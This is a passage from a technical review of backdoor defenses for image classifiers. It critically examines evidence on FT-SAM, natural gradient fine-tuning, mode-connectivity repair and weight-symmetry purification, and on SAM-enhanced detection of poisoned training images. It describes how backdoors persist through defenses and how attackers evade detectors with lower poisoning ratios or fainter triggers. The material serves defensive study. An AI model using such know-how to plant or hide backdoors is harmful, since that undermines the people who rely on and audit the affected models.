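Their measurements rely on a score for how strongly each neuron responds to the trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced this score, the trigger-activated change (TAC). A "neuron" here is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter and the map of activations it produces. For channel k of layer l,

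TAC = average over test images x of ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(δ(x))‖

where Fₖ(x) is the channel's activation map for image x, and δ(x) is the same image with the trigger added. If the trigger changes four values in the map by 0.03 each and leaves the rest alone, that image contributes √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06.

Computing TAC requires the trigger, so researchers can use it but defenders can't. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues therefore call it an oracle metric in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025).

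A neuron can have a high TAC without contributing much to the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues approximate the network's scores for a triggered image as W(x̂ + TAC) + b, where x̂ holds the features just before the final layer, W and b are that layer's weights and biases, and TAC is here the signed change in each feature. An increase in a feature pushes the image toward the target class only if the final layer gives that feature more weight for the target class than for the others.

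### Weight norms before and after purification

Zhu and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of PreAct-ResNet18, which has 512 neurons with 4,608 weights each and holds about a fifth of the network's weights. For each of ten attacks, they trained a backdoored model on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 5% and plotted each neuron's weight norm against its TAC. They compared the backdoored models with the same models after plain fine-tuning and after FT-SAM.

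In the backdoored models, the norms mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.4 and rose with TAC for all ten attacks. Plain fine-tuning barely changed them. FT-SAM lowered them overall, especially at higher TAC, and narrowed their spread. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the purified network relies more evenly on its neurons, so a few neurons are less likely to dominate a decision.

But the BadNets results don't fit the explanation well. At the same 5% poisoning ratio, plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 89.52% to 2.50% for the single-target version and from 65.85% to 0.93% for the all-to-all version. FT-SAM reduced it to almost the same levels, 2.12% and 0.91%. Since plain fine-tuning made only minor changes to the norms across all the attacks, it removed these two backdoors without much shrinkage in the measured layer. Shrinking large neurons might still be necessary to remove the blended or LF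 backdoors, which plain fine-tuning leaves in place.

### Gradients and perturbations

To see why the two methods change the weights by such different amounts, Zhu and colleagues computed the gradient for each of the 512 neurons on one batch of 256 clean images and sorted the neurons by TAC. Under plain fine-tuning, all the gradients were tiny and showed no clear relationship with TAC. Under FT-SAM, they were much larger and rose with TAC.

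The measurement was taken on the first batch of the first epoch, so both methods started from the same backdoored weights. It therefore explains the first update well but doesn't cover the roughly 1,000 that follow. The size of a gradient also doesn't determine whether the update will shrink or enlarge the neuron.

They then measured how far SAM's inner step moves each neuron. Ordinary SAM perturbs large-norm neurons more than small-norm ones, and the adaptive form strengthens this tendency by design.

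The result for ordinary SAM is harder to reconcile with the gradient measurements. Ordinary SAM's perturbation is the plain gradient rescaled to length ρ, so a neuron with a larger perturbation must also have a larger plain gradient. If large-norm neurons have larger plain gradients and also tend to have high TAC, the plain gradients should rise with TAC, but Zhu and colleagues saw no significant differences. The trend may exist but be too faint to see among such small values.

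The FT-SAM paper also includes t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional features as points on a plane. Images with the trigger still form a tight cluster after plain fine-tuning, but they scatter among the clean images after FT-SAM. The paper also uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. After FT-SAM, the highlighted area is a deer's head instead of the trigger. These pictures are consistent with the low attack success rate but are weak evidence of its cause, because t-SNE can distort distances and any method that stopped the trigger from working might produce similar pictures.

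### Why large neurons have high TAC anyway

Part of the correlation between norm and TAC comes from the definition of TAC. All 512 neurons in the layer receive the same input, so when a trigger changes that input, each neuron's output changes by its weights applied to the same difference. Doubling a neuron's weights therefore doubles its TAC, whether or not the neuron is involved in the backdoor.

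Zheng and colleagues use a similar relationship. They bound how much any change to the image can alter a channel's output by multiplying the spectral norms of all the earlier layers by that of the channel's own weights. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector.) All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so only the channels' own weights affect their ranking. But the bound applies to every change to an image, including ordinary noise.

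To test how much of the correlation is specific to the backdoor, one could plot norm against TAC for a network that never had a backdoor, using the same triggers. If the slope were similar, the original plots would mainly show that large filters have large outputs.

In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that some layers contained a few channels with extremely high TAC, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds. They then removed every channel whose bound was more than a chosen number of standard deviations above its layer's average. They report that this reduced the ASR of several attacks with a negligible loss of accuracy and required no data. So in those models, channels with outlying weights contributed to the backdoor and weren't only correlated with it. But removing a channel also removes the direction of its weights, so this doesn't show that shrinking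 its weights would have been enough.

Iwahana and colleagues, however, report that existing methods for finding backdoor neurons without the trigger, including the one based on large weights, often agree poorly with TAC. Their own defense estimates the shift that a trigger causes in the features and fine-tunes the model to classify clean images correctly despite that shift. It has no term aimed at weight norms, and they report that it suppresses backdoors on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet.

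### Equal shrinkage in percentage terms

FT-SAM lowers the norms most in neurons with high TAC, but this alone doesn't show that it targets the backdoor. Shrinking every neuron's norm by the same percentage would also produce larger decreases at high TAC and narrow the spread of norms, because large-norm neurons tend to have high TAC. For example, if two neurons had hypothetical norms of 0.40 and 0.25 and both shrank by 20%, to 0.32 and 0.20, the larger would lose 0.08 and the smaller 0.05, and the gap between them would narrow from 0.15 to 0.12.

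Shrinking all the features that reach the final layer by the same percentage also wouldn't remove a backdoor. It would weaken the trigger's push toward the target class and the evidence for the correct class by the same factor, so apart from the effect of the bias terms, the model would still predict the same class. The measurements therefore support the explanation only if high-TAC neurons shrink by a larger percentage than the others. An earlier version of Zhu and colleagues' paper describes FT-SAM as uniformly reducing the norms of all neurons, while the conference version emphasizes the larger decreases at high TAC. Plotting the percentage change against TAC would show which description fits better.

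### Layers where the norm doesn't matter

In some layers, the size of the weights has no effect on the network's output. Batch normalization rescales each channel's output to a standard mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and offset. Halving a filter's weights halves its output, but batch normalization directly after the filter reverses the change.

VGG19-BN has batch normalization after every convolution, so shrinking a filter doesn't weaken its response. FT-SAM still removed most backdoors from that network. It must have worked by changing the learned scales, the fully connected layers or the direction of the filter weights.

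PreAct-ResNet18 is different because it normalizes before each convolution. Each of its eight blocks contains two convolutions. The output of the first goes straight into a normalization, so its scale has no effect. The block adds the output of the second to the block's input, which a skip connection carries forward, so shrinking the second convolution changes the balance between the two. Zhu and colleagues measured the second convolution of the last block, so the norms they report affect the network's output. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their measurements, but it limits how far the explanation extends to other layers and networks.

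Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by combining each convolution with the normalization after it into a single matrix and measuring that matrix. The same approach would give a meaningful measure of neuron size in VGG19-BN.

### What SAM does to features in general

Research on SAM outside backdoor defense gives little reason to expect it to shrink weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) trained a network of 100 ReLU neurons to imitate a network with three. With the largest perturbation radius, ρ = 0.6, only 10 of the 100 neurons were active on any training example. SAM had deactivated the other 90 by pushing their inputs below zero, where a ReLU outputs zero. The weight norms grew as ρ increased, whereas weight decay shrinks them.

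Their derivation shows how this happens. For small ρ, a SAM step is approximately a gradient step on

L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖

For a two-layer network with squared loss, the size of the gradient depends partly on how active the neurons are, so penalizing it also penalizes activity. Working out the update for a single training example x gives two changes to ordinary training:

- The learning rate for fitting the data is multiplied by 1 + ρ‖∇f‖/√L, where f is the network's output.
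- The input to each neuron falls by an extra amount proportional to ρ√L/‖∇f‖ and to the neuron's current activation.

The silencing effect is a poor explanation for how FT-SAM removes backdoors. It does nothing to a neuron that clean images don't activate, and it fades as the loss approaches zero. It would therefore barely affect a neuron that responds only to the trigger in a model that already fits its clean data.

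SAM's effect on the learning rate grows as the loss falls. If ρ‖∇f‖ is 0.1, the effective learning rate doubles when √L is 0.1 and rises elevenfold when √L is 0.01. By this analysis, FT-SAM on a well-fitted model resembles plain fine-tuning with a much higher learning rate. This agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding that doubling the learning rate of plain fine-tuning helped about as much as switching to SAM. But the derivation covers ordinary SAM in a two-layer network, so it only suggests what might happen in PreAct-ResNet18 with adaptive SAM and cross-entropy loss.

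Deep networks behave in more complicated ways. In a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using SAM with ρ = 0.6, 77% of the ReLU units in the last group of blocks were active, compared with 100% after ordinary training. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the mechanism was more complex in networks that normalize before each convolution or use attention.

In PreAct-ResNet18, they did find that the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features fell steadily as ρ rose on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. SAM might therefore also remove a backdoor by compressing the features into fewer directions, if the trigger relies on a direction that clean images barely use. They trained their networks from scratch and did not test backdoors, so this is only a conjecture.

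According to their summary of related work, Wen and colleagues (2023) analyzed SAM's behaviour near a minimum and showed that some variants minimize the trace of the Hessian. That result is about curvature and doesn't imply that SAM will shrink large neuron weights.

### Do the backdoor neurons still respond?

If FT-SAM disables the neurons behind a backdoor, their responses to triggered images should change. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested this in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, using a measure they call the backdoor existence coefficient. They used TAC to select the backdoor-related neurons in each layer of the original model, then measured how similarly those neurons responded to triggered images in the original, purified and clean models.

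The coefficient is 1 if the purified model responds exactly like the backdoored one and 0 if it is no more similar to it than the clean model is. For example, if a layer of the purified model had a similarity of 0.8 to the backdoored model and the same layer of the clean model had 0.4, the layer's score would be (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. The final coefficient is the average of the layers' scores.

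Purified models kept high coefficients even when their ASR was close to zero. FT-SAM was among the defenses with relatively low coefficients, along with i-BAU and SAU, another defense whose objective resembles adversarial training. So FT-SAM seems to change these neurons more than some other defenses, but it preserves much of their original response.

This doesn't refute the shrinking explanation, because the similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, ignores the overall scale of the responses. If FT-SAM shrank all the selected neurons in a layer by the same factor and changed nothing else, the similarity would stay at 1 even though the neurons had become weaker.

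### Experiments that would isolate the norms

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a similar question, whether low-rank features explain SAM's benefit, by producing such features without SAM. They added a narrow layer to a model that matches images with captions, which forced it to use fewer feature directions. Its error in retrieving images fell from 23.3% to 22.7%, but its error in retrieving text rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM reduced these errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points, respectively, so low-rank features alone couldn't explain its benefit.

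Researchers could test the shrinking explanation in the same way, by changing the norms separately from everything else:

| Experiment | Result if shrinkage explains FT-SAM |
|---|---|
| Rescale each filter of the backdoored model to its norm after FT-SAM, keeping its direction | The backdoor weakens |
| Rescale each filter of the purified model back to its original norm | The backdoor returns |
| Run FT-SAM but reset every filter to its original norm after each update | The backdoor survives |
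| Fine-tune with a weight penalty on high-TAC neurons only, then on equally many random neurons | Only the penalty on high-TAC neurons removes the backdoor |

The two rescaling experiments need no training, so they would take minutes on the existing models. In PreAct-ResNet18, they should start with the second convolution of each block, where the norm affects the output.

Zhu and colleagues' closest experiment is the plain weight penalty, but the penalty acted on every weight during fine-tuning, so the directions could change as well as the norms. They reported accuracy, ASR and DER for it, but not neuron norms. With the norms, they could have compared a penalized model and an FT-SAM model whose neurons had shrunk by the same amount. If the FT-SAM model still had a much lower ASR, something other than shrinkage would have to explain the difference.

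## Measurements and theory of the loss surface

The usual explanation of FT-SAM is that a backdoored model sits in a sharp minimum and an optimizer biased toward flat regions moves it out. In their main text, Zhu and colleagues write about helping the model escape its local minimum, but they measure weight norms, gradients and perturbations there, not curvature. Another group, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, computed the Hessian of clean, backdoored and purified models in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), and repeated the analysis a year later when they introduced FIP.

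### Curvature before and after purification

Most measurements are on PreAct-ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. A clean model had a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 20.1. For eight attacks, the backdoored models had values between 514 and 718 before any defense, about 26 to 36 times as high.

Karim and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored models on about 500 clean images. They tried plain fine-tuning on the whole network and on the last layer alone, and compared both with their own method, natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF). NGF changes only the last layer, using the update

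w ← w − η F⁻¹ ∇L

where F is the Fisher information matrix of that layer. Multiplying by F⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions that barely affect the model's predictions. Each cell below gives the largest eigenvalue, then the ASR in percent.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | Trojan | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any defense | 573.8 / 100 | 715.5 / 100 | 616.3 / 100 | 564.2 / 100 |
| Plain FT, last layer | 556.1 / 98.27 | 541.7 / 97.29 | 613.0 / 96.25 | 446.5 / 93.58 |
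| Plain FT, all layers | 4.42 / 4.87 | 4.65 / 4.77 | 3.41 / 3.78 | 2.34 / 4.73 |
| NGF, last layer | 2.79 / 1.86 | 2.43 / 0.38 | 2.74 / 2.64 | 1.19 / 1.17 |

Curvature and ASR fall together. The trace also drops, from 6,625.8 to 25.36, when plain fine-tuning removes the BadNets backdoor. In the FIP paper, Karim and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalue during training. It is similar for clean and backdoored models at first but clearly differs after about 100 epochs, once the backdoored models have both high accuracy and a high ASR. They report similar results for five other networks and for a 12-class subset of ImageNet.

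Plain fine-tuning of the whole network, which does nothing to seek out flat regions, brought the curvature down to between 2 and 5, well below the clean model's 20.1. The purified models were also less accurate than the clean model, which had an accuracy of 95.21%, while the NGF models had between 84% and 91%. So, at least by this measure, the purified models ended up in a flatter part of the loss surface instead of returning to the clean model's.

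The figures also don't separate flatness from the distance the weights moved. In the single-weight classifier used earlier, at w = 7 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step of plain fine-tuning moves the weight by 0.000009, while a natural-gradient step, which divides by the squared gradient, moves it by about 11. The effect is less extreme in a network because gradients differ across real images, but NGF can still get around the small-gradient problem in a way that doesn't depend on the shape of the minimum.

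Karim and colleagues also ran SAM. Applying it only to the last layer left the ASR between 82% and 92% on six attacks. Applying it to all layers beat plain fine-tuning on all seven attacks they tried, by about two points at most. They consider this consistent with their smoothness hypothesis. But they don't report the curvature of the SAM models, so even this paper, which has both SAM results and Hessian measurements, doesn't connect the two.

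### Which images the loss covers

A Hessian depends on the loss and the images used to compute it. In 2023, Karim and colleagues stated that they computed the loss on the clean training set. But in the appendix of the FIP paper, they describe it as the loss on all the training images, including the triggered ones, with their true labels, estimated from one batch of 200 images. With a poisoning ratio of 10%, about 20 of those 200 would carry the trigger.

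The attacker trained the model to put those 20 images in the target class, so under their true labels the model gets nearly all of them wrong. The backdoored model is therefore not at a minimum of the measured loss, sharp or flat.

A hypothetical model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the effect on the curvature. For a triggered image, it gives the attacker's class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃᵇ), which is 99.9% when a = b = √7.

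| Label used for the triggered image | Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's class | 0.012 and 0.001 | 0.013 |
| The true class | 1.01 and −1.00 | 0.013 |

Changing the label makes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue 85 times as large without changing the model. This happens because one part of the Hessian, in real networks too, is the output error multiplied by the curvature of the network's scores. The error is close to 0 for an image the model fits and close to 1 for an image it confidently gets wrong.

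If the measurements did include triggered images with true labels, part of the link between curvature and ASR follows from the choice of images. A working backdoor causes large errors on those images, and removing it eliminates most of those errors, so the curvature would tend to fall whatever happened to the loss on clean images.

The negative eigenvalue also invalidates the step in FIP's derivation where Karim and colleagues bound the largest eigenvalue by the trace. Here the largest eigenvalue is about 80 times the trace. This probably does little harm to FIP itself, because it computes its penalty on clean images, where the model is close to a minimum. The reported traces are also all larger than the corresponding eigenvalues.

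The figures in the two papers are not independent, so it is hard to tell which description of the data is correct. For the four attacks in the table, both papers give identical eigenvalues and traces before any defense, although they describe the data differently. The figures after purification are also identical, but the 2023 paper reports them for NGF and the 2024 paper for FIP. The FIP paper also gives 16 figures for the ANP defense, and each has the same two decimals as the 2023 figure for plain fine-tuning of all layers (8.42 and 4.42, or 45.36 and 25.36), which would practically never happen with independent measurements.

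There is at most one set of measurements, and the comparison between purification methods deserves little weight. The large gap between clean and backdoored models may well be real, but it is uncertain whether the gap exists on clean images, which are the only images a defender's optimizer uses.

### A check from the learning rate

The optimizer gives an indirect test of this. On a quadratic surface with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the blended model's curvature of 715.5, the factor is about −6, so the weights would overshoot the minimum and end up further away at each step. They stay near the minimum only if λ is below 2/η, which is 200 at this learning rate. Momentum of 0.9 raises the limit to 380.

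Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate and momentum, and plain fine-tuning left their blended backdoor mostly intact and barely changed the neuron norms they measured. A model with a curvature of 715 on its clean images would very likely have changed more. Either Zhu and colleagues' backdoored models were much flatter on clean data than those of Karim and colleagues, or the 715 was measured partly on triggered images.

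The quadratic approximation of the loss surface holds only near the minimum, so I would not rely on it too heavily. A model that leaves a narrow valley might settle in a wider one nearby with its backdoor intact.

Still, the arithmetic might explain part of the disagreement about plain fine-tuning. Karim and colleagues fine-tuned at the same learning rate and did remove the blended backdoor, as one would expect if their models started in sharper minima. Pham and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate helped about as much as SAM. This also fits, because doubling the rate halves the curvature at which the weights become unstable.

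### How much rescaling could explain

Rescaling the weights can change the Hessian without changing the function, so differences in weight size might account for some of these gaps. When batch normalization directly follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by c divides the curvature in those weights by c². Going from 616.3 to 20.1 this way would require weights 5.5 times as large. Two networks trained on the same schedule with the same weight decay are unlikely to differ that much, so rescaling alone probably doesn't explain the gap between clean and backdoored models.

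Differences in weight scale could easily explain smaller gaps. Weights only about 26% larger would account for the drop in curvature from 4.42 after plain fine-tuning to 2.79 after NGF. Neither paper reports weight norms or a measure such as adaptive sharpness, so rankings of purified models by curvature mean little.

### The Lipschitz argument

Karim and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that backdoored models should be sharper. A gradient is L-Lipschitz if moving the weights by a distance d never changes it by more than L·d, in which case no eigenvalue of the Hessian can exceed L. In their theorem, the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant L_c on clean images and L_b on triggered images with true labels. They conclude that L_c < L_b and that the gradient of the backdoored model's overall loss has the larger constant, L_b. They interpret this as support for sharper minima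 in backdoored models.

A higher upper bound on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue doesn't imply a higher eigenvalue. In the toy network with loss (ab − 1)², any bound that covers both (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) must be at least 18, but the largest eigenvalue at (1, 1) is 4.

The constants also describe a loss function over a region of weights, and the clean and backdoored models are two points in that region. On clean images alone, both models have the same loss function and therefore the same L_c. The theorem could at most explain a difference in a loss that includes triggered images, so it does not support the 2023 description of the measurements.

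Karim and colleagues argue for the strict inequality L_c < L_b in words in the appendix. They compare the backdoored weights with a slightly changed copy. They argue that a few weights are very sensitive to the trigger, so a small change makes the model ignore it and the gradient on triggered images drops sharply, while the gradient on clean images changes less. They base the inequality on this one pair of weights.

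The Lipschitz constant of a gradient over a region depends only on the two points between which the gradient changes most relative to their distance. Suppose a model has a single weight θ. Its gradient is θ on triggered images, and on clean images it is 0 up to θ = 1 and 2(θ − 1) after that. Only the triggered gradient changes between 0 and 1, but over a region that extends past 1, the Lipschitz constant is 2 for the clean gradient and 1 for the triggered one.

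Averaging the loss over clean and triggered images weakens the conclusion further. If 10% of the images carry triggers, the constant of the average loss is at most 0.9 L_c + 0.1 L_b. If L_b is five times L_c, this bound is 1.4 L_c. At a 1% poisoning ratio it is only 1.04 L_c, although the ASR can still be high.

The verbal argument also assumes that small weight changes disable the backdoor. This is close to what the theory is meant to explain, and it fits poorly with the blended and LF backdoors that survive plain fine-tuning.

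### When a trigger acts like a change in the weights

Karim and colleagues reason that the loss surface must be rough because a faint trigger causes a large change in the prediction. This confuses sensitivity to the input with sensitivity to the weights, but the two coincide in one simple case, which may provide a better argument for their intuition. The derivation here is not theirs.

Suppose the first layer computes Wx + c, where x is the image and c is a bias, and the trigger adds a fixed pattern δ to every image. The layer's output for a triggered image is Wx + Wδ + c. Changing the bias from c to c + Wδ therefore makes the network process every clean image as if it carried the trigger. If the backdoor works, the network now misclassifies nearly all clean images outside the target class, and the clean loss is very high. So there is a point at distance ‖Wδ‖ from the backdoored weights where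 the model fails on clean data. A clean model unaffected by the pattern does not fail this way at the corresponding point.

This is why SAM could weaken backdoors without using any triggered images, provided its radius is large enough and its inner step goes in roughly the right direction. The gradient on clean images may not point that way. The argument also concerns the loss some distance from the current weights. A confident model's loss could be almost flat at those weights but rise sharply nearby, and the Hessian at those weights would not show the rise.

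Convolutional networks complicate this because a convolution applies the same bias at every position, so it can't exactly reproduce the effect of a patch in one corner. Researchers could test the idea by adding the trigger's effect to the first layer's output and measuring how far the weights must move to reproduce that effect.

### Straight paths from the backdoored to the fine-tuned model

Curvature describes the loss immediately around one model. To see what lies between two models, one can evaluate a series of mixtures of their weights,

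w(t) = (1 − t) · w_backdoored + t · w_fine-tuned

for t from 0 to 1. Pham and colleagues did this in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* for ResNet18 models with an ordinary BadNets backdoor, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Along the path, the loss and accuracy on clean images stayed almost unchanged. The loss on triggered images rose gradually, and the ASR fell to nearly zero at the fine-tuned end.

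So the two models lie in a single region of low clean loss, with no barrier between them, and only part of that region contains the backdoor. "Escaping a sharp minimum" is therefore a poor description of how fine-tuning removed this backdoor. The result suggests that removal is difficult because the clean loss is nearly the same at both models, which leaves the optimizer little gradient to follow from one to the other.

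A loss surface can contain a flat path even where its Hessian has a large eigenvalue. In the BadNets model measured by Karim and colleagues, the Hessian's trace was 6,625.8 and its largest eigenvalue was 573.8. If no eigenvalue was negative, at most 11 of the roughly 11 million directions could have had curvature that high. The average curvature was about 0.0006. A step of length 0.05 would raise the loss by about 0.7 in the direction of highest curvature and by less than a millionth in a direction of average curvature. Fine-tuning can therefore move the weights a long way in the flat directions.

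The path is also limited because it covers a single direction and both ends come from the same training run. The loss along it depends on how the network's weights are arranged. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. Swapping the neurons, together with their outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the original and the swapped version, each neuron has an incoming weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. High loss between two models therefore doesn't show that they compute different functions.

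### Curved paths, and when they fail to leave the backdoor

Zhao and colleagues proposed a defense based on paths in 2020, called mode connectivity repair (MCR). As Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, describe it, the defender slightly fine-tunes the backdoored model and connects the two versions with a curve,

w(t) = (1 − t)² · w_A + 2t(1 − t) · w_M + t² · w_B

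where w_A and w_B are the two models. The defender trains only the middle point w_M, by minimizing the clean loss at randomly chosen points on the curve, and then picks a model partway along it.

Peng and colleagues plotted the loss along such a curve for a PreAct-ResNet18 with an SSBA backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of its images poisoned. The loss on triggered images stayed low along the whole curve, so the backdoor kept working, and the ASR after MCR was still 92.06%. In the BadNets experiment of Pham and colleagues, the fine-tuned end of the curve had lost its backdoor. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, slight fine-tuning hadn't removed it, and training the curve on clean images did nothing to move the curve out of the backdoored region. A path with low loss on clean images can therefore consist entirely of models that keep the backdoor.

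Independent tests of MCR have given conflicting results. Against the blended attack at a 5% poisoning ratio, Peng and colleagues found an ASR of 99.01% after MCR, with almost no loss of accuracy. At a 10% ratio, Karim and colleagues found an ASR of 9.77%, but accuracy fell by nearly 14 points. The choice of point on the curve and the amount of clean data probably affect the results a lot.

### The weight-symmetry method

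Peng and colleagues get around the problem by using the neuron-swapping effect on purpose. Their defense, two-stage symmetry connectivity (TSC), works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored model and reorder the neurons in each layer so that their activations on clean images differ as much as possible from the original order. The copy still computes exactly the same function.
2. Train a curve between the original and the copy on clean images, and take the model at t = 0.4.
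3. Reorder that model's neurons to match the original as closely as possible.
4. Train another curve between the original and the reordered model, and again take the point at t = 0.4.
5. Fine-tune slightly and repeat, for three rounds in total.

At t = 0.4, the model in step 2 is 36% original, 16% reordered copy and 48% trained middle point. Mixing mismatched neurons damages both the normal behaviour and the backdoor, but the clean images repair only the normal behaviour. In the SSBA example, the loss on triggered images rose sharply along the first curve. The loss on clean images also rose, so the method needs steps 3 and 4.

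Like the Lipschitz argument, the theorem of Peng and colleagues compares upper bounds. Under some conditions on the activations and weight norms, the bound on the average loss along a curve is higher when the features of the two end models are further apart. This doesn't prove that the loss is higher, and the bound also rises for clean images, as they acknowledge, so the plotted losses are better evidence.

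The next table gives accuracy and ASR for some of their supervised tests, in which each defense used 5% clean data. LC is another name for CLA, and ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Image set | Attack (poisoning ratio) | Before | MCR | FT-SAM | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets (5%) | 92.64 / 88.74 | 92.17 / 7.62 | 92.19 / 3.50 | 89.19 / 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended (5%) | 93.66 / 99.61 | 93.23 / 99.01 | 93.00 / 29.59 | 90.14 / 10.53 |
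| CIFAR-10 | Blended (1%) | 93.76 / 94.88 | 93.62 / 93.10 | 93.00 / 49.36 | 91.12 / 12.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SSBA (5%) | 93.27 / 94.91 | 92.94 / 92.06 | 92.71 / 2.87 | 89.43 / 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | LC (5%) | 93.31 / 98.33 | 92.94 / 99.94 | 92.59 / 57.18 | 90.04 / 2.38 |
| ImageNet100 | Blended (0.5%) | 84.44 / 94.32 | 85.58 / 94.97 | 83.40 / 75.43 | 76.58 / 12.63 |
| ImageNet100 | LF (0.5%) | 84.24 / 98.87 | 85.70 / 97.70 | 83.80 / 70.48 | 78.78 / 5.39 |

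TSC has the lowest ASR in every row, but it loses roughly 2 to 5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 8 on ImageNet100. It also takes more computation than FT-SAM. TSC trains two curves in each of three rounds, at 200 epochs per curve, which makes 1,200 passes over the clean sample, while FT-SAM needs 100 epochs with two gradients per step.

FT-SAM does far worse here than in the original tests, where its ASR against the clean-label attack at a 5% poisoning ratio was 5.70%. It keeps nearly all of the model's accuracy in these runs, even on ImageNet100, where most of the backdoor remains. This is what one would expect if the perturbation radius were too small, although differences in how the two groups trained their backdoored models could also contribute.

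Because the curves can use any training loss, TSC also works on models trained without labels. Peng and colleagues applied it to backdoored image encoders trained on unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, then trained simple classifiers on top of the encoders. For a classifier of house numbers, MCR left an ASR of 65.58% and TSC left 10.26%. For a classifier of traffic signs, MCR did slightly better, leaving 0.54% compared with 1.68% for TSC.

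## Tests on backdoors trained with sharpness-aware minimization

The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes FT-SAM as a method designed to escape sharp local minima. Researchers have also used SAM to train models on poisoned data from the start, for reasons other than testing a defense, and the backdoors mostly came out stronger or harder to remove. If backdoors could exist only in sharp regions, this training should have weakened or prevented them.

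### Training on poisoned images with SAM

*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses SAM to find the altered images in an untrusted training set. Many detectors train a temporary model on the suspect data and look for images whose internal features differ from those of the rest of their class. This works only if the model reacts strongly to the trigger, so an attacker can evade detection by altering fewer images or using a fainter trigger. When Zhang and colleagues cut the poisoning ratio from 5% to 1% and the blend ratio from 0.2 to 0.1, the average area under the curve for detection, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7.

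They defined the strength of a backdoor as the average TAC (trigger-activated change) of the two neurons with the highest TAC. Across attacks, detectors and poisoning ratios, this strength had a correlation of 0.71 with detection performance. They therefore wanted an optimizer that would strengthen the backdoor, and chose SAM.

Their theoretical argument covers a two-layer ReLU network and one poisoned image with the label 0. Compared with ordinary training, a SAM step increases the input to an active neuron j if

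aⱼ < −σⱼ / [(1 − p) ‖∇f‖²]

where aⱼ is the neuron's outgoing weight, σⱼ its current activation, f the network's output and p the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. The condition reflects the two effects that Andriushchenko and colleagues found in similar networks. SAM fits each label faster, which strengthens neurons that push the output toward that label, and it also damps activity in general. Fitting outweighs damping when aⱼ is strongly negative. Nothing in the condition mentions a trigger, so it holds equally for a clean image with the label 0. SAM strengthens whatever the labels reward, and in a poisoned training set they reward the trigger.

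The main experiment used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with ten attacks at a 5% poisoning ratio and ρ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues ran five existing detectors on an ordinary model and on a SAM-trained one. The table averages their results over the ten attacks. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags.

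| Detector | TPR, ordinary training | TPR, with SAM | FPR, ordinary training | FPR, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | 42.3 | 72.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| SCAn | 84.2 | 87.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Spectral Signature | 58.9 | 83.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| AC | 67.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Beatrix | 13.6 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

SAM raised the average TPR of every detector. It also more than doubled AC's FPR, which on CIFAR-10 means discarding about 3,400 clean images instead of 1,500. The TPR gains were smaller or absent where detection already worked. On a second image set, labeled GTSRB in the paper's text and Tiny ImageNet in its table, SAM lowered AC's TPR for BadNets from 96.4% to 91.0%.

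Part of the gain comes from rescaling the features before detection, which Zhang and colleagues did because SAM also spread out the features of clean images within a class. SAM contributed most of the gain on the blended attack, where Beatrix detected 5.0% of the poisoned images with neither change, 27.1% with rescaling alone, 79.8% with SAM alone and 99.8% with both.

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as weak if its poisoning ratio is 1% or lower or if its poisoned images are hard to separate from clean ones in the model's features, as with Adap-Blend. With SAM, AC's TPR for Adap-Blend rose from 1.5% to 97.1%, while its FPR rose from 7.1% to 7.6%. SAM also clearly improved detection at poisoning ratios of 1% and 0.5%. At 0.1%, the average TPR stayed below 60% even with SAM, but the trigger worked on only 31.8% of images, so SAM had little backdoor effect to amplify.

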